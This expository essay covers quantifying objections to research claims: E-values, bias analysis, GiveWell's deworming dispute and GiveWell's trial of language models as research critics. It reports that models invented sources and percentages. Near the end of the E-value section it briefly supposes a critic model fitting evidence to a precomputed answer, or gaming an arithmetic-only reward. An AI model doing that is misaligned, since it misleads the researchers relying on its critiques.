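ProReviewer, Fang and colleagues' system, also has no tool for doing calculations. At each step it can read a section of the manuscript, look up an item such as a table or equation, or finish, and it records claims, questions and notes in a log as it goes. This suits finding a claim in the introduction that the experiments don't support, but is less suited to working out what a number should have been.

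### The feedback experiment at ICLR 2025

Vague criticism is a common complaint about peer review. At one language-processing conference in 2023, authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly because the criticisms were vague or superficial. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback from a language model could get reviewers to improve their reviews.

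Before reviewing began, a study at ICLR 2025 randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups. All of a paper's reviewers would get feedback in the first group, half would in the second, and none would in the third. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicks, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that was unconstructive or merely repeated the review. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

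The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews. It judged another 2,692 good enough to need no feedback, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests. Authors never saw the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback accounts for roughly 17 percentage points. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average and adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions, as counted by a language model. Across the whole feedback group, including those who changed nothing, reviews grew by an average of 14 words more than in the control group.

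Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The share is probably lower for revised reviews in general, because Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Length may also have raised the share, since Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people overrate long reviews.

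The feedback also made authors' replies to their reviewers 6% longer and the reviewers' answers 5.5% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nearly half of the system's comments were requests to make a concern about methods specific enough for the authors to act on. The next most common were requests to name particular analyses, comparisons or references. One reviewer had complained that a paper applied its method to too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Another had objected that three theorems rested on a strong assumption. After the feedback, this reviewer cited earlier work that did not need the assumption and asked the authors to discuss that case.

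Both comments improved but ended as requests. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to sharpen reviewers' existing points, not to suggest new ones, so the experiment could not show whether reviewers would supply an estimate if someone asked. It did show that a fair number of busy reviewers will make a criticism more specific after one automated prompt, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to ask for an estimate.

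In a later trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. Reviewers used the models mainly to polish their writing (74%) and to understand the paper (67%). The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). However, even the permissive policy prohibited reviewers from asking a model to assess the paper, and 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if models did the criticising.

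### What a model would learn from reviews

Developers already train models on reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems, including OpenReviewer, a small language model trained on 79,000 expert reviews. This training makes a model more likely to write what the reviewers wrote. If other reviews resemble those that Fichtl and colleagues analysed, the model would learn to name a weakness, usually recommend something, and ask for a new experiment or analysis about a quarter of the time. It would see few examples of a reviewer working out the answer, unless reviewers calculate much more often than their instructions suggest. Another system in the survey, Remor, is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that includes actionable suggestions, which would also encourage it to make recommendations.

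General-purpose models make such requests even more readily than people do. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review the same papers under the referees' instructions, it attached a recommendation to every weakness, and 61% of those recommendations were for new experiments or analyses. Newer reviews may also be worse training data than older ones. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 188,198 reviews from two AI conferences and found that, since language models became available, reviewers have written more summary and more about clarity, and less about originality and whether others could replicate the work. Language models wrote some of that text, so a model trained on it would partly be copying other models.

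A critic model's reader usually can't carry out such an analysis, so authors' replies might be better training material than the reviews. When a referee asks for an analysis and the author reports the result, the exchange shows how much the objection changed the number. But authors may leave out analyses that went badly, so a model trained on their replies could learn to predict that most objections barely change the number.

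## Using sensitivity analysis to measure how much an objection matters

Zhang and Small's method gives the size of the bias that would overturn a result. To judge whether an objection is tenable in Bross's sense, a critic also needs to know how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce that much bias. The best-known way to calculate this came from the debate over smoking.

### How strong Fisher's gene had to be

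Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues showed in *Smoking and lung cancer* that Fisher's gene could explain smokers' ninefold risk only if it were at least nine times as common among them as among non-smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that only carriers of the gene get lung cancer. Smokers then get nine times as much cancer only if nine times as many of them are carriers. If some non-carriers get cancer too, their cases narrow the gap in risk between the two groups, so the gene would have to be spread even more unevenly. Since at most 100% of smokers can be carriers, the argument rules out any factor that more than 11% of non-smokers have. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, which puts the limit for them below 2%.

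Other evidence besides this calculation counted against Fisher's hypothesis. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes its rejection to time trends, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and genes don't change that fast. Cornfield and colleagues also tested a suggestion by another critic, Berkson, that the non-smokers in these studies were unusually healthy. If so, the difference between the groups should have shrunk as the studies went on, but it grew.

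Researchers have since found genetic variants associated with both smoking and lung cancer. As Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016) recount in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, one analysis concluded that Fisher was partially right, because the variants seemed to raise the risk of lung cancer by some route other than the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Others replied that cigarettes per day is a poor measure of how much tobacco smoke a person takes in. The variants do not raise the risk in non-smokers.

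### The modern bound

Cornfield and colleagues' condition covers only the confounder's link to the exposure. The confounder also has to affect the disease, and *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) combines both links in one formula.

A risk ratio is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Let *a* be the number of times as common the confounder is among exposed people (here, smokers) as among unexposed people, and let *b* be the factor by which it multiplies the risk of disease. The derivation is short for a confounder that people either have or lack, if the exposure itself does nothing:

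1. Call the risk for people without the confounder 1, so that the risk for people with it is *b*.
2. If a share *p* of the exposed have the confounder, their average risk is 1 + (*b* − 1)*p*.
3. The share among the unexposed is *p*/*a*, so their average risk is 1 + (*b* − 1)*p*/*a*.
4. Dividing the first average by the second gives the false risk ratio that the confounder produces. This ratio rises with *p*, so it is largest when every exposed person has the confounder and *p* is 1.
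5. At that point the ratio is *b* / (1 + (*b* − 1)/*a*), which simplifies to *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1).

Confounding can therefore inflate a risk ratio by at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). Ding and VanderWeele prove that this limit also holds when the exposure does have an effect, when the confounder has many levels, and when there are several confounders. If *b* is very large, the limit is close to *a*, which gives Cornfield and colleagues' condition again. If *b* is more modest, the limit is much lower. For example, a gene nine times as common among smokers that multiplied the risk of cancer by nine could produce a risk ratio of at most 81/17, or about 4.8.

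Readers can easily mistake *a* for the confounder's effect on exposure. Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023) make this mistake in *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* when they write that Cornfield's confounder would have to make people nine times as likely to smoke. Leppälä (2023) points out in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that there is no such requirement. If nearly everyone smoked, a gene could be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers while making its carriers only slightly more likely to smoke.

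We can get a single number by assuming that the two links are equally strong. Setting *a* = *b* and the limit equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives *a*² − 2RR·*a* + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). This is the E-value, the smallest strength that both links could have if confounding alone produced the result. It is 9 + √72, or about 17.5, for a risk ratio of 9, and 1.3 + √0.39, or about 1.9, for a risk ratio of 1.3.

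The links need not be equal. A critic with a particular confounder in mind may know roughly how unevenly it is spread, and the table gives the *b* it would then need.

| How many times as common the confounder is among the exposed (*a*) | *b* needed to explain a risk ratio of 1.3 | *b* needed to explain a risk ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | Impossible |
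| 2 | 1.9 | Impossible |
| 10 | 1.3 | 81 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 15.5 |

So the bare objection "there may be confounding" is much weaker against a risk ratio of 9 than against one of 1.3. To explain a ratio of 9, a hidden factor would have to be at least as strong as smoking appears to be, and a critic who can't name a candidate should probably drop the objection. A factor that is twice as common in one group and doubles the risk would be enough to explain a ratio of 1.3. Plenty of things about people's income, diet and habits might do that, so the objection deserves an answer even though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

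The formula also works for the lower end of a confidence interval. In the caffeine study, the lower end was 1.1, which gives an E-value of 1.4. Cocaine use could have made the result inconclusive if it was 1.4 times as common among the coffee drinkers and made low birth weight 1.4 times as likely. For smoking, Ding and VanderWeele used a historical study with a risk ratio of 10.73 and an interval from 8.02 to 14.36. The E-values are 21 for the estimate and 15.5 for the lower end.

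### Hormone therapy, where the objection won

In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned more than 18,000 women to hormones or a placebo. *Statistical adjustment for a measure of healthy lifestyle doesn't yield the truth* (2008) summarises the results: combined hormones had no overall effect on heart attacks or perhaps increased them, and oestrogen alone had no effect.

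Díaz and colleagues write that a sensitivity analysis would have shown how fragile the earlier finding was. A confounder whose association with hormone use had an odds ratio of only 1.13 could have explained the finding away. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) The odds ratio would be 1.13 if, for example, 50% of the women who didn't take hormones and 53% of those who did had some healthy habit. Díaz and colleagues cite Yu, Small and Rosenbaum's *The information in covariate imbalance in studies of hormone replacement therapy* (2021) for the 1.13 figure.

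The 1.13 probably refers to statistical significance. Under the bound, an imbalance this small can change a risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.13, even if the habit completely determines who gets heart disease. That could have been enough to make the benefit indistinguishable from chance, but not to make a useless drug appear to halve the risk.

The actual differences between the women were much larger. Yu and colleagues found that, in one of the observational datasets, the initial studies had ignored enormous imbalances in socioeconomic factors that predicted the outcomes. They doubt that looking more closely at these imbalances would have led anyone to the right answer, though it would have made people more worried. A critic who asked for one more adjustment might even have been reassured. In *Statistical adjustment for a measure of healthy lifestyle doesn't yield the truth*, current users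 still appeared to have a lower risk of heart attack after adjustment, contrary to the trial.

Hormones could still help in some cases, even though the evidence was weak. *Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease* (Pimentel and Yu, 2024) reports that later analyses of trials and observational data consistently found less heart disease among women who started hormones soon after menopause. Its own analysis of 53,045 women from the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative found a statistically significant benefit only for those who started in their fifties.

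### COVID-19 vaccines, where it lost

Sceptics about COVID-19 vaccines have argued that vaccinated people fell ill less often because they were healthier or more careful to begin with. *The impossible confounder* (Costa, 2025) examines how likely this explanation is. Early observational studies estimated the risk ratio for symptomatic infection at about 0.08 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and about 0.25 for AstraZeneca's.

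Costa simulated 30,000 random confounders. Each was between 1 and 10 times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated, and multiplied the risk of illness by a factor between 0.01 and 1. The draws were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a factor between 0.01 and 0.1 was as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. Costa reports that 1.4% of these confounders could explain the Pfizer result and 5.8% could explain the AstraZeneca result. With wider ranges, the Pfizer figure rose to 3.9%.

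The first two percentages do not follow from the method as Costa describes it. A confounder passed the test if the product of its two numbers was no greater than the observed risk ratio. With the stated ranges, about 20% of draws would pass for Pfizer and about 45% for AstraZeneca. The test is also wrong, because a factor passes most easily when it is equally common in both groups, and such a factor cannot confound anything.

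The E-value is a sounder basis for the same conclusion. A risk ratio of 0.08 means that unvaccinated people had 1/0.08, or 12.5, times the risk, for which the E-value is 24.5. Carelessness, for example, could account for the result if it were 24.5 times as common among the unvaccinated and multiplied the risk by 24.5. The first condition is not so extreme, since it would be met if 49% of unvaccinated people and 2% of vaccinated people were careless. The second is much harder to believe, because carelessness would have to multiply the risk by at least 12.5 however unevenly it was spread between the groups. Being careful would then have to prevent 92% of illness, as much as the vaccine appeared to.

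The E-value for AstraZeneca's vaccine is 7.5, and care would have to prevent at least 75% of illness, so the objection is somewhat stronger for this vaccine. Costa notes that randomised trials had also found that vaccines worked, and anyone who blames confounding has to explain those results separately.

### Criticisms of the E-value

An E-value does not show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. Two studies with a risk ratio of 1.3 have the same E-value even if one adjusted for every confounder doctors could think of and the other adjusted for none. The vitamin C result looked safe from confounding for the same reason.

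E-values are also easy to report without much thought, because anyone can calculate one from the published result alone. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of septic shock in which patients on two steroids were 3.7 percentage points less likely to die or go to a hospice than patients on one. According to the study's E-value analysis, a confounder could explain this difference if it made both the treatment and the outcome 37% more likely. Whether 37% is a lot depends on how doctors chose which patients got the second drug.

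Díaz and colleagues add that experts can't judge the strength of a confounder nobody has named. They cite earlier critics who object that some E-value analyses assume equally strong links and a confounder that every exposed person has. Díaz and colleagues also write that the method can't handle complicated sets of confounders.

Ding and VanderWeele answer most of these objections in their paper. Assuming that every exposed person has the confounder is the worst case, so in any other case the confounder would have to be stronger to explain away the result. This is a good reply for an author whose result survives the test, but it is less useful to a critic, who can say only that a confounder of the stated strength *might* be enough. In response to the objection about equal links, they recommend publishing a table of many combinations of *a* and *b*, including extreme ones, and treat a single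 threshold as the minimum to report. Their proof covers several confounders at once, though *a* and *b* then compare the most extreme combinations of those confounders and are harder to guess. They agree with the critics' main complaint that anyone who picks values for *a* and *b* is making an assumption.

### Quantitative bias analysis

In quantitative bias analysis, the analyst makes that assumption openly, choosing values for the flaw and calculating what the result would have been without it. Imagine a study in which coffee drinkers have 1.3 times the lung cancer risk of other people, but nobody recorded who smoked. Suppose that 20% of the coffee drinkers and 10% of the others smoke, and that smoking multiplies the risk by nine. The average risks in steps 2 and 3 of the derivation are then 2.6 and 1.8, so smoking alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.44. Dividing 1.3 by 1.44 gives the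 critic a competing estimate of 0.90, which means that coffee does not raise the risk.

The corrected ratio depends heavily on the inputs. If only 12% of the coffee drinkers smoke, it is 1.19. An analyst who is unsure of the inputs can draw them at random many times and report the range of corrected results. The method also covers measurement error and biased selection of participants, which the E-value formula was not designed for.

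Díaz and colleagues give an example where the unknown is a number that people can look up. Nifurtimox is a drug for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart decades later. In one long study, 16 of 55 treated patients (29%) had no sign of the parasite in their blood after 30 years, even counting everyone who had dropped out as a failure. More than 90% of the untreated group had dropped out, so a critic could fairly say that there was nothing to compare the 29% with. But the drug's effect would still be statistically significant as long as fewer than 19% of such patients would have cleared the infection without it. Earlier studies estimated that rate at 2% to 5%, so the objection was correct but didn't change the conclusion.

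Researchers seem to do sensitivity analyses less often than they could, though the evidence is indirect and doesn't include a rate. Díaz and colleagues imply that the original hormone studies did none. Ding and VanderWeele wrote in 2015 that science would be better served if every observational study at least reported how much confounding would overturn its result, which suggests that most did not.

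### Steps for a critic model

A language model could turn "this ignores confounding" into a break-even value as follows:

1. Take the risk ratio and its interval from the paper. If the ratio is below 1, divide 1 by it, and do the same to both ends of the interval.
2. Calculate the E-value for the ratio and for the end of the interval nearest to 1.
3. Name a confounder that the study did not adjust for.
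4. Look up how common it is in each group and how much it raises the risk.
5. Calculate *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). If this is less than the risk ratio, the confounder can't explain the whole result, and the critic should say how much of it could remain.
6. Otherwise, use the shares from step 4 to calculate a corrected result. If only one of the two links is known, report how strong the other would have to be.

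In one of Leppälä's examples, the conclusion depends on the third and fourth steps. A review of seven studies found less type 2 diabetes among people who had been breastfed as babies, with an odds ratio of 0.61. Diabetes in the mother is a possible confounder, and it is associated with diabetes in the child at an odds ratio of 3.4. Under one version of the bound, this confounder could explain the finding if mothers who never breastfed were at least 1.35 times as likely to have diabetes as mothers who did. Another review had put that ratio at about 1.36, so the objection looked plausible.

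Leppälä then added that probably fewer than 30% of the mothers who breastfed had diabetes. That caps the odds ratio between not breastfeeding and the mother's diabetes at about 1.63, below the 5.7 that a second version of the bound requires, so the mother's diabetes can't explain the finding. Three of the seven studies had adjusted for parental diabetes and other factors, and the adjustment barely changed their combined result.

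A model could mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio at the first step. The two are close when a disease is rare, but if 90% of one group and 50% of another fall ill, the odds ratio is 9 and the risk ratio is 1.8. The model would then report an E-value of 17.5 instead of 3.

A model could also dismiss confounders one at a time when several together could explain the result. A confounder that is 1.5 times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by 1.5 can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most 1.125, which is too little to explain a ratio of 1.3. Three independent confounders of that strength could multiply it by up to 1.42, enough to account for the whole association.

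A model is most likely to make something up in the fourth step. Even with real sources, it could calculate the break-even value first and then look for a study that puts the confounder just above it. Díaz and colleagues want researchers to fix the plausible range before they do the analysis. A developer could require the same of a model by having it write down *a* and *b* before it sees the study's result.

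Many claims have no risk ratio from which to calculate an E-value. For the claim of 1,000 piano tuners, the break-even value is the share of households that would need a piano, 93%. No general formula gives that number, so the critic has to build a model of the city, and a scorer would have to check that model as well as the arithmetic. A short program can check an E-value's arithmetic, but not whether 20% of coffee drinkers smoke. A language model rewarded only for correct arithmetic could attach an E-value to every study it read without ever naming a confounder.

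## Recalculating a claim by changing one assumption

People who publish a number often publish the calculation behind it, so a critic can replace one input, rerun the same steps and report the new total without building a separate calculation. For example, a critic might accept the estimate of 54 piano tuners except for its assumption that 1 in 20 households has a piano. Using the Fresno State worksheet's figure of 1 in 5 instead raises the total to 216.

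Recalculating is quick, and it makes the source of the disagreement clear because the two totals share every other input. The author should accept the new total if the critic is right about that one input and the author is right about the rest, but a critic who also doubts the rest may not believe it.

The piano calculation only multiplies its inputs, so quadrupling one quadruples the answer. Other models add up benefits over decades, discount the later ones and adjust for weak evidence. Changing one input in these models may require changing another, which a critic can easily miss. This happened in a dispute about the value of deworming children.

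### Forty years of extra income

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, has funded programmes that give schoolchildren cheap drugs against parasitic worms. Its main reason is that dewormed children may earn more as adults. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from one randomised trial in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment.

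GiveWell measured the benefit in natural logarithms of income, in which a gain of 0.01 is a rise of about 1%. Until 2022 its calculation went roughly as follows:

1. The average effect across the three surveys was 0.109, or about 11.5% more income.
2. GiveWell thought this implausibly large. Before seeing the trial it would have expected about 1%, so it kept only 13% of the measured effect, which left 0.014.
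3. It discounted this for the eight years before a treated child starts work and made some other adjustments. The first working year was then worth about 0.0056, which GiveWell rounds to 0.006.
4. It assumed that the gain would stay the same for 40 years of work, and discounted each later year by a further 4%. At that rate 40 years are worth 20.6 times the first one, and 20.6 × 0.0056 is 0.115.

In 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for cost-effective ways to make people happier, objected to the last step's assumption that the gain stays constant. The measured effect had fallen from 0.234 in the first survey to 0.185 in the second and 0.066 in the third, a decline of about 12% a year over ten years. If each year's gain is 88% of the previous year's, 40 years of gains add up to 8.3 times the first year's gain. The total is then 0.046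 (McGuire and colleagues give 0.047), which is 60% less than GiveWell's total.

A 60% cut in a programme's estimated value would have affected funding. GiveWell's bar for a grant was ten times the value of giving the same money to poor people as cash, so a programme would still meet the bar after the cut only if it had started at 25 times or more. McGuire and colleagues calculated that nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would fall below the bar.

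The two totals were not fully comparable, because GiveWell's included the 4% discount and the critics' did not. If both are discounted, the decaying benefit is worth 6.5 times the first year's benefit, and the cut is 68%. If neither is discounted, it is worth 8.3 times the first year's benefit, compared with 40 times in GiveWell's total, and the cut is about 80%. McGuire and colleagues disclosed both alternatives, and of the three figures, 60% was the most favourable to GiveWell.

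### Why 60% became 10%

Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied in the comments that the critics, McGuire and colleagues, had probably used the wrong starting value. They took 0.006, the average of all three surveys, as the initial effect and applied the decline from there. If the effect really declines, it must have been above that average at the beginning, and the first survey alone would give 0.012.

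Cohen said that GiveWell would not rely fully on the decline, which could be due to chance, and that it would discount a smaller measured effect less. He guessed that the right reduction was between 10% and 30%. If GiveWell had applied a reduction of that size since late 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. The critics first replied that they had only tried to change as little of GiveWell's model as possible. In February 2023, McGuire added a note to the top of the post, accepting the higher starting value as reasonable and giving the reduction as 10–30%.

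GiveWell published its own recalculation two months later. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, applied a separate discount to each survey. He kept 7% of the first effect, 8% of the second and 19% of the third, which left gains of about 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. These gains decline by only about 3% a year and total 0.093. Cohen then averaged this total equally with the old model's 0.115 to get 0.104, which is 10% lower than the old total.

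The table shows these changes one at a time. GiveWell published the final cut and the totals of 0.115 and 0.093; the other rows follow from the inputs above.

| Calculation | Total | Cut from 0.115 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain, discounted at 4% | 0.115 | None |
| Gain falls 12% a year from the average effect, no discount | 0.046 | 60% |
| The same, discounted at 4% | 0.036 | 68% |
| The same, starting from the first survey's effect | 0.078 | 32% |
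| Separate discount for weak evidence in each survey, so the gain falls 3% a year | 0.093 | 19% |
| Half weight on the row above, half on a constant gain | 0.104 | 10% |

The starting value accounts for most of the difference, since correcting it reduces the cut from 68% to 32%. The total is very sensitive to this value. In GiveWell's model, people start work eight years after treatment, two years before the first survey. If the 12% decline was already under way in those two years, the starting value should be 0.0155 instead of 0.012, and the cut is only 13% before GiveWell makes any of its other changes.

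How much each change seems to matter also depends on the order of the changes. In a comment on Cohen's update, McGuire first adopted GiveWell's new starting value, then compared the two rates of decline. A decline of 13% a year, his figure for the raw data, gave a cut of 49%, and GiveWell's 3% gave a cut of 19%. The separate discounts therefore accounted for 30 percentage points in his comparison and 13 in the table.

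### Was the discount allowed to move?

The critics had found the separate discounts hardest to accept. Before McGuire and colleagues published, GiveWell had told them that its 87% discount already made deworming's benefit very small. Without that discount, the total would be 0.885, and a 60% cut would still leave 0.354, three times the figure GiveWell used. McGuire and colleagues thought that when a critic finds an error in one part of a model, the author should correct that part rather than loosen another to get the old answer back.

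Cohen's defence was that the discount results from how GiveWell combines its prior expectation with the trial's result, and isn't a separate input. GiveWell gives more weight to whichever is more precise. In his example, the prior expectation is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the study finds 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Each weight is one divided by the standard deviation squared, which is 16 for the expectation and 1 for the study. The combined estimate is (16 × 0.5 + 10)/17, or 1.06, which is 11% of what the study found. If the study had found 5, the combined estimate would be 0.76, or 15% of the finding. Halving the finding therefore lowers the estimate by 28%, but a critic who halved it and still multiplied by 11% would lower the estimate by 50%.

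Cohen's mathematics is right, but he assumes a constant effect before considering the surveys, so combining each survey with that assumption was bound to flatten the decline. He acknowledges that the result depends on this assumption and that the method is informal. McGuire remained confused about how the spreadsheet produced the discounts. A commenter on the original post had suggested that GiveWell formally state its prior before seeing the result, because adjusting afterwards leaves more room for motivated reasoning. That seems the right lesson from the exchange, for critics as well as for GiveWell.

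To support the assumption, Cohen looked for other studies that had followed people's incomes into adulthood after some childhood programme or condition. He found ten, and at first counted three with declining effects, three with increasing effects and four with mixed effects. McGuire checked one of the three studies with increasing effects, a study of height and earnings by Swedish researchers, and saw that the effect grew for men but declined for women. GiveWell moved it to the mixed group. McGuire also objected to counting the studies equally, because one had followed up only about 50 people.

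Nobody knows whether the Kenyan gains faded, and the surveys' figures for earnings, excluding household spending, suggest why. The effect on earnings fell from 0.234 to 0.069 to 0.039 log points, while the comparison group's average earnings rose from $330 to $1,165 to $2,133. Converted to dollars, the effect is about $87, $83 and $85 a year. The dewormed group's lead hardly changed in dollars but shrank as a percentage because the comparison group's earnings grew.

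If that growth was real, the benefit did decay in percentage terms, which is how GiveWell values gains. But some of the growth probably wasn't real. The researchers did not count farm profits until the second survey, and a quarter of the participants were still in school at the first. Average spending in the comparison group was also lower in the third survey than in the second, which is odd if their earnings had nearly doubled. A further survey is under way.

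### What the critics' number achieved

GiveWell already knew that the effects looked smaller in later surveys. It had said so in one sentence on its website, without explaining why its model ignored the decline. A critic who wrote "the benefits may fade" would have told GiveWell nothing new. The 60% figure made the assumption look important enough to defend. When GiveWell tried to defend it in public, it concluded that it had given the issue too little weight and promised the institute a prize.

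By 2023, the number had also shifted the two sides' debate from whether benefits fade to where the curve starts, how far to trust each survey and how much weight to give a constant effect. Each of these questions has a figure attached, so a reader who disagrees with GiveWell about one can work out how much it matters. For example, putting all the weight on decay gives a cut of 19%.

However, GiveWell's revised figure of 0.104 was much closer to its original 0.115 than to the critics' 0.047, so a reward for closeness to the revised figure would have favoured the original claim over the critique. McGuire and colleagues wrote that they had no strong view on whether the effects decay and were following the only long-run data available, and they never said they believed 0.047. They had recalculated GiveWell's answer with one assumption changed, which is a smaller task than estimating the value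 of deworming.

The post wrongly gave the reduction as 60% for about six months before McGuire added the correction. GiveWell is an unusually good audience because it publishes its spreadsheets and had a researcher willing to write a long reply. A less patient author could have used the mistake about the starting value as an excuse to ignore the whole critique.

The adjustment had little effect on grants. It lowered GiveWell's estimate for one programme in Lagos from 9.9 times the value of cash to 8.9, but in most places it didn't change whether a programme qualified. The best Kenyan programme was at 38.3 times before the adjustment and would have qualified even if that estimate had been cut by 60%.

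### GiveWell tries AI critics

Three years after the deworming dispute, GiveWell tested whether language models could find such problems. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the trial. Red teaming research means deliberately looking for its weaknesses. The trial ran from May to September 2025 and covered six kinds of programme: water chlorination, treatment of acute malnutrition, syphilis screening in pregnancy, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and insecticide-treated bed nets.

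For each programme, a researcher first had ChatGPT 5 Pro compile a 15–20 page summary of the academic literature. The researcher then gave a model the summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents, and told it to think of 20–30 criticisms, check whether the report already dealt with each, judge how much each would affect cost-effectiveness, and select the 15 best by novelty and impact. The prompt included suggested categories, such as weak evidence and implementation problems, and a question about why someone from the target community would say the programme won't work. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as critics and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

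GiveWell's specialists then read the results. About 85% of the critiques were unlikely to affect the bottom line or misunderstood GiveWell's work. Some criticized data that GiveWell didn't use. When GiveWell invited outsiders to do better, it reported that the models were no help in filtering their own output. By December 2025, its informal impression was that about 30% of critiques were relevant, mainly because newer models invented less and understood the context better. It had not repeated the test systematically.

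Across the six areas, GiveWell lists 17 critiques that it thought worth investigating. Its staff already had eleven of these concerns, but the documents the models saw didn't include them. The other six were new. One new critique was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that no chlorination trial had taken place in a severe flood year. GiveWell hasn't checked the claim about the trials. Another new critique was that improvements in housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to bed nets.

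The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, including an hour reading critiques, so GiveWell spent a little over an hour for each new idea. That seems worthwhile in areas its staff had researched little, such as syphilis, where the literature summary included studies they hadn't seen. For bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years, the models rarely produced anything new to its staff.

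All six new ideas were objections without a usable number, but GiveWell could still use them, just as Small could use his collaborators' worries about football players. One objection was that the malnutrition model counts weight some children would have gained anyway, because programmes weigh them at admission, when they tend to be lightest, and again when they leave. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate, but its model also omits benefits such as antibiotics and referrals. GiveWell is now looking for another way to model the whole programme.

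### Invented sources and invented percentages

The models made up some of their evidence. One model argued that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. The model could not substantiate the focus groups when a researcher asked about them, and GiveWell could find no trace of them. GiveWell still considers the concern plausible and plans to ask officials about it. Another model cited probably non-existent World Health Organization alerts about a form of penicillin.

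The models also estimated how much a problem mattered, typically in the form "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%", without any solid basis. GiveWell suspects this was because they could not work with its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, which have many linked sheets. Without running the calculation, a model can't determine how changing an input would affect the total.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It required the model to state the potential size of each critique's impact and told it to choose critiques partly by that size. A model that couldn't calculate the impact could follow these instructions only by guessing, and a larger guess made a critique more likely to be selected.

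An impact figure is easy to test if it comes with the input that would produce it. GiveWell lowers its estimate for preventive malaria drugs by 6% because some parents don't give their children the second and third doses at home. One of the models questioned whether GiveWell knew how many parents give these doses. Suppose the model had added that the problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15–25%. If the programme's value is proportional to this adjustment, GiveWell would have to lower its estimate by 20–30% instead of 6%. A malaria specialist can say whether that is likely, and blood tests can settle it. GiveWell is paying for such tests in Burkina Faso.

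One commenter on GiveWell's post about the trial pointed out that the critique about cloudy water cited no sources, which a human critic would have given. Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, replied that asking for heavy citations at the start had made the critiques worse, so staff asked for sources only when a critique looked credible. The commenter also wondered whether the models had repeated concerns that GiveWell had already published. Phillips said that the rediscovered concerns were not in GiveWell's public writing on those topics. He had not rigorously tested whether a researcher would have learned more by spending the 75 minutes reading the literature.

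### A critic that runs the spreadsheet

In 2026 an outside developer who posts as Tsondo took up GiveWell's invitation. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* argues that the fault lay in giving one model all the documents and asking for everything at once. Tsondo divided the work among several copies of a model, each with its own instructions:

1. One copy splits the subject into narrow topics.
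2. Others investigate one topic each and propose criticisms. They receive a note of which data GiveWell uses and which adjustments it already makes, so that they don't attack something that isn't in the model.
3. A verifier checks every factual claim and citation.
4. A quantifier writes and runs code on GiveWell's actual spreadsheet, changing the input that a criticism concerns and recording how far the result moves.
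5. Two more copies argue for and against each criticism.
6. The last one writes up what is left.

The fourth step automates this section's method. The system produced 31 critiques on water chlorination for about $30. Thirty passed the verifier and 28 survived the argument, and Tsondo reports that none contained an invented source. He rates four as critical, including one that people use chlorine less over time. That critique is similar to the deworming one, since both concern a benefit that GiveWell treats as constant but that may decline.

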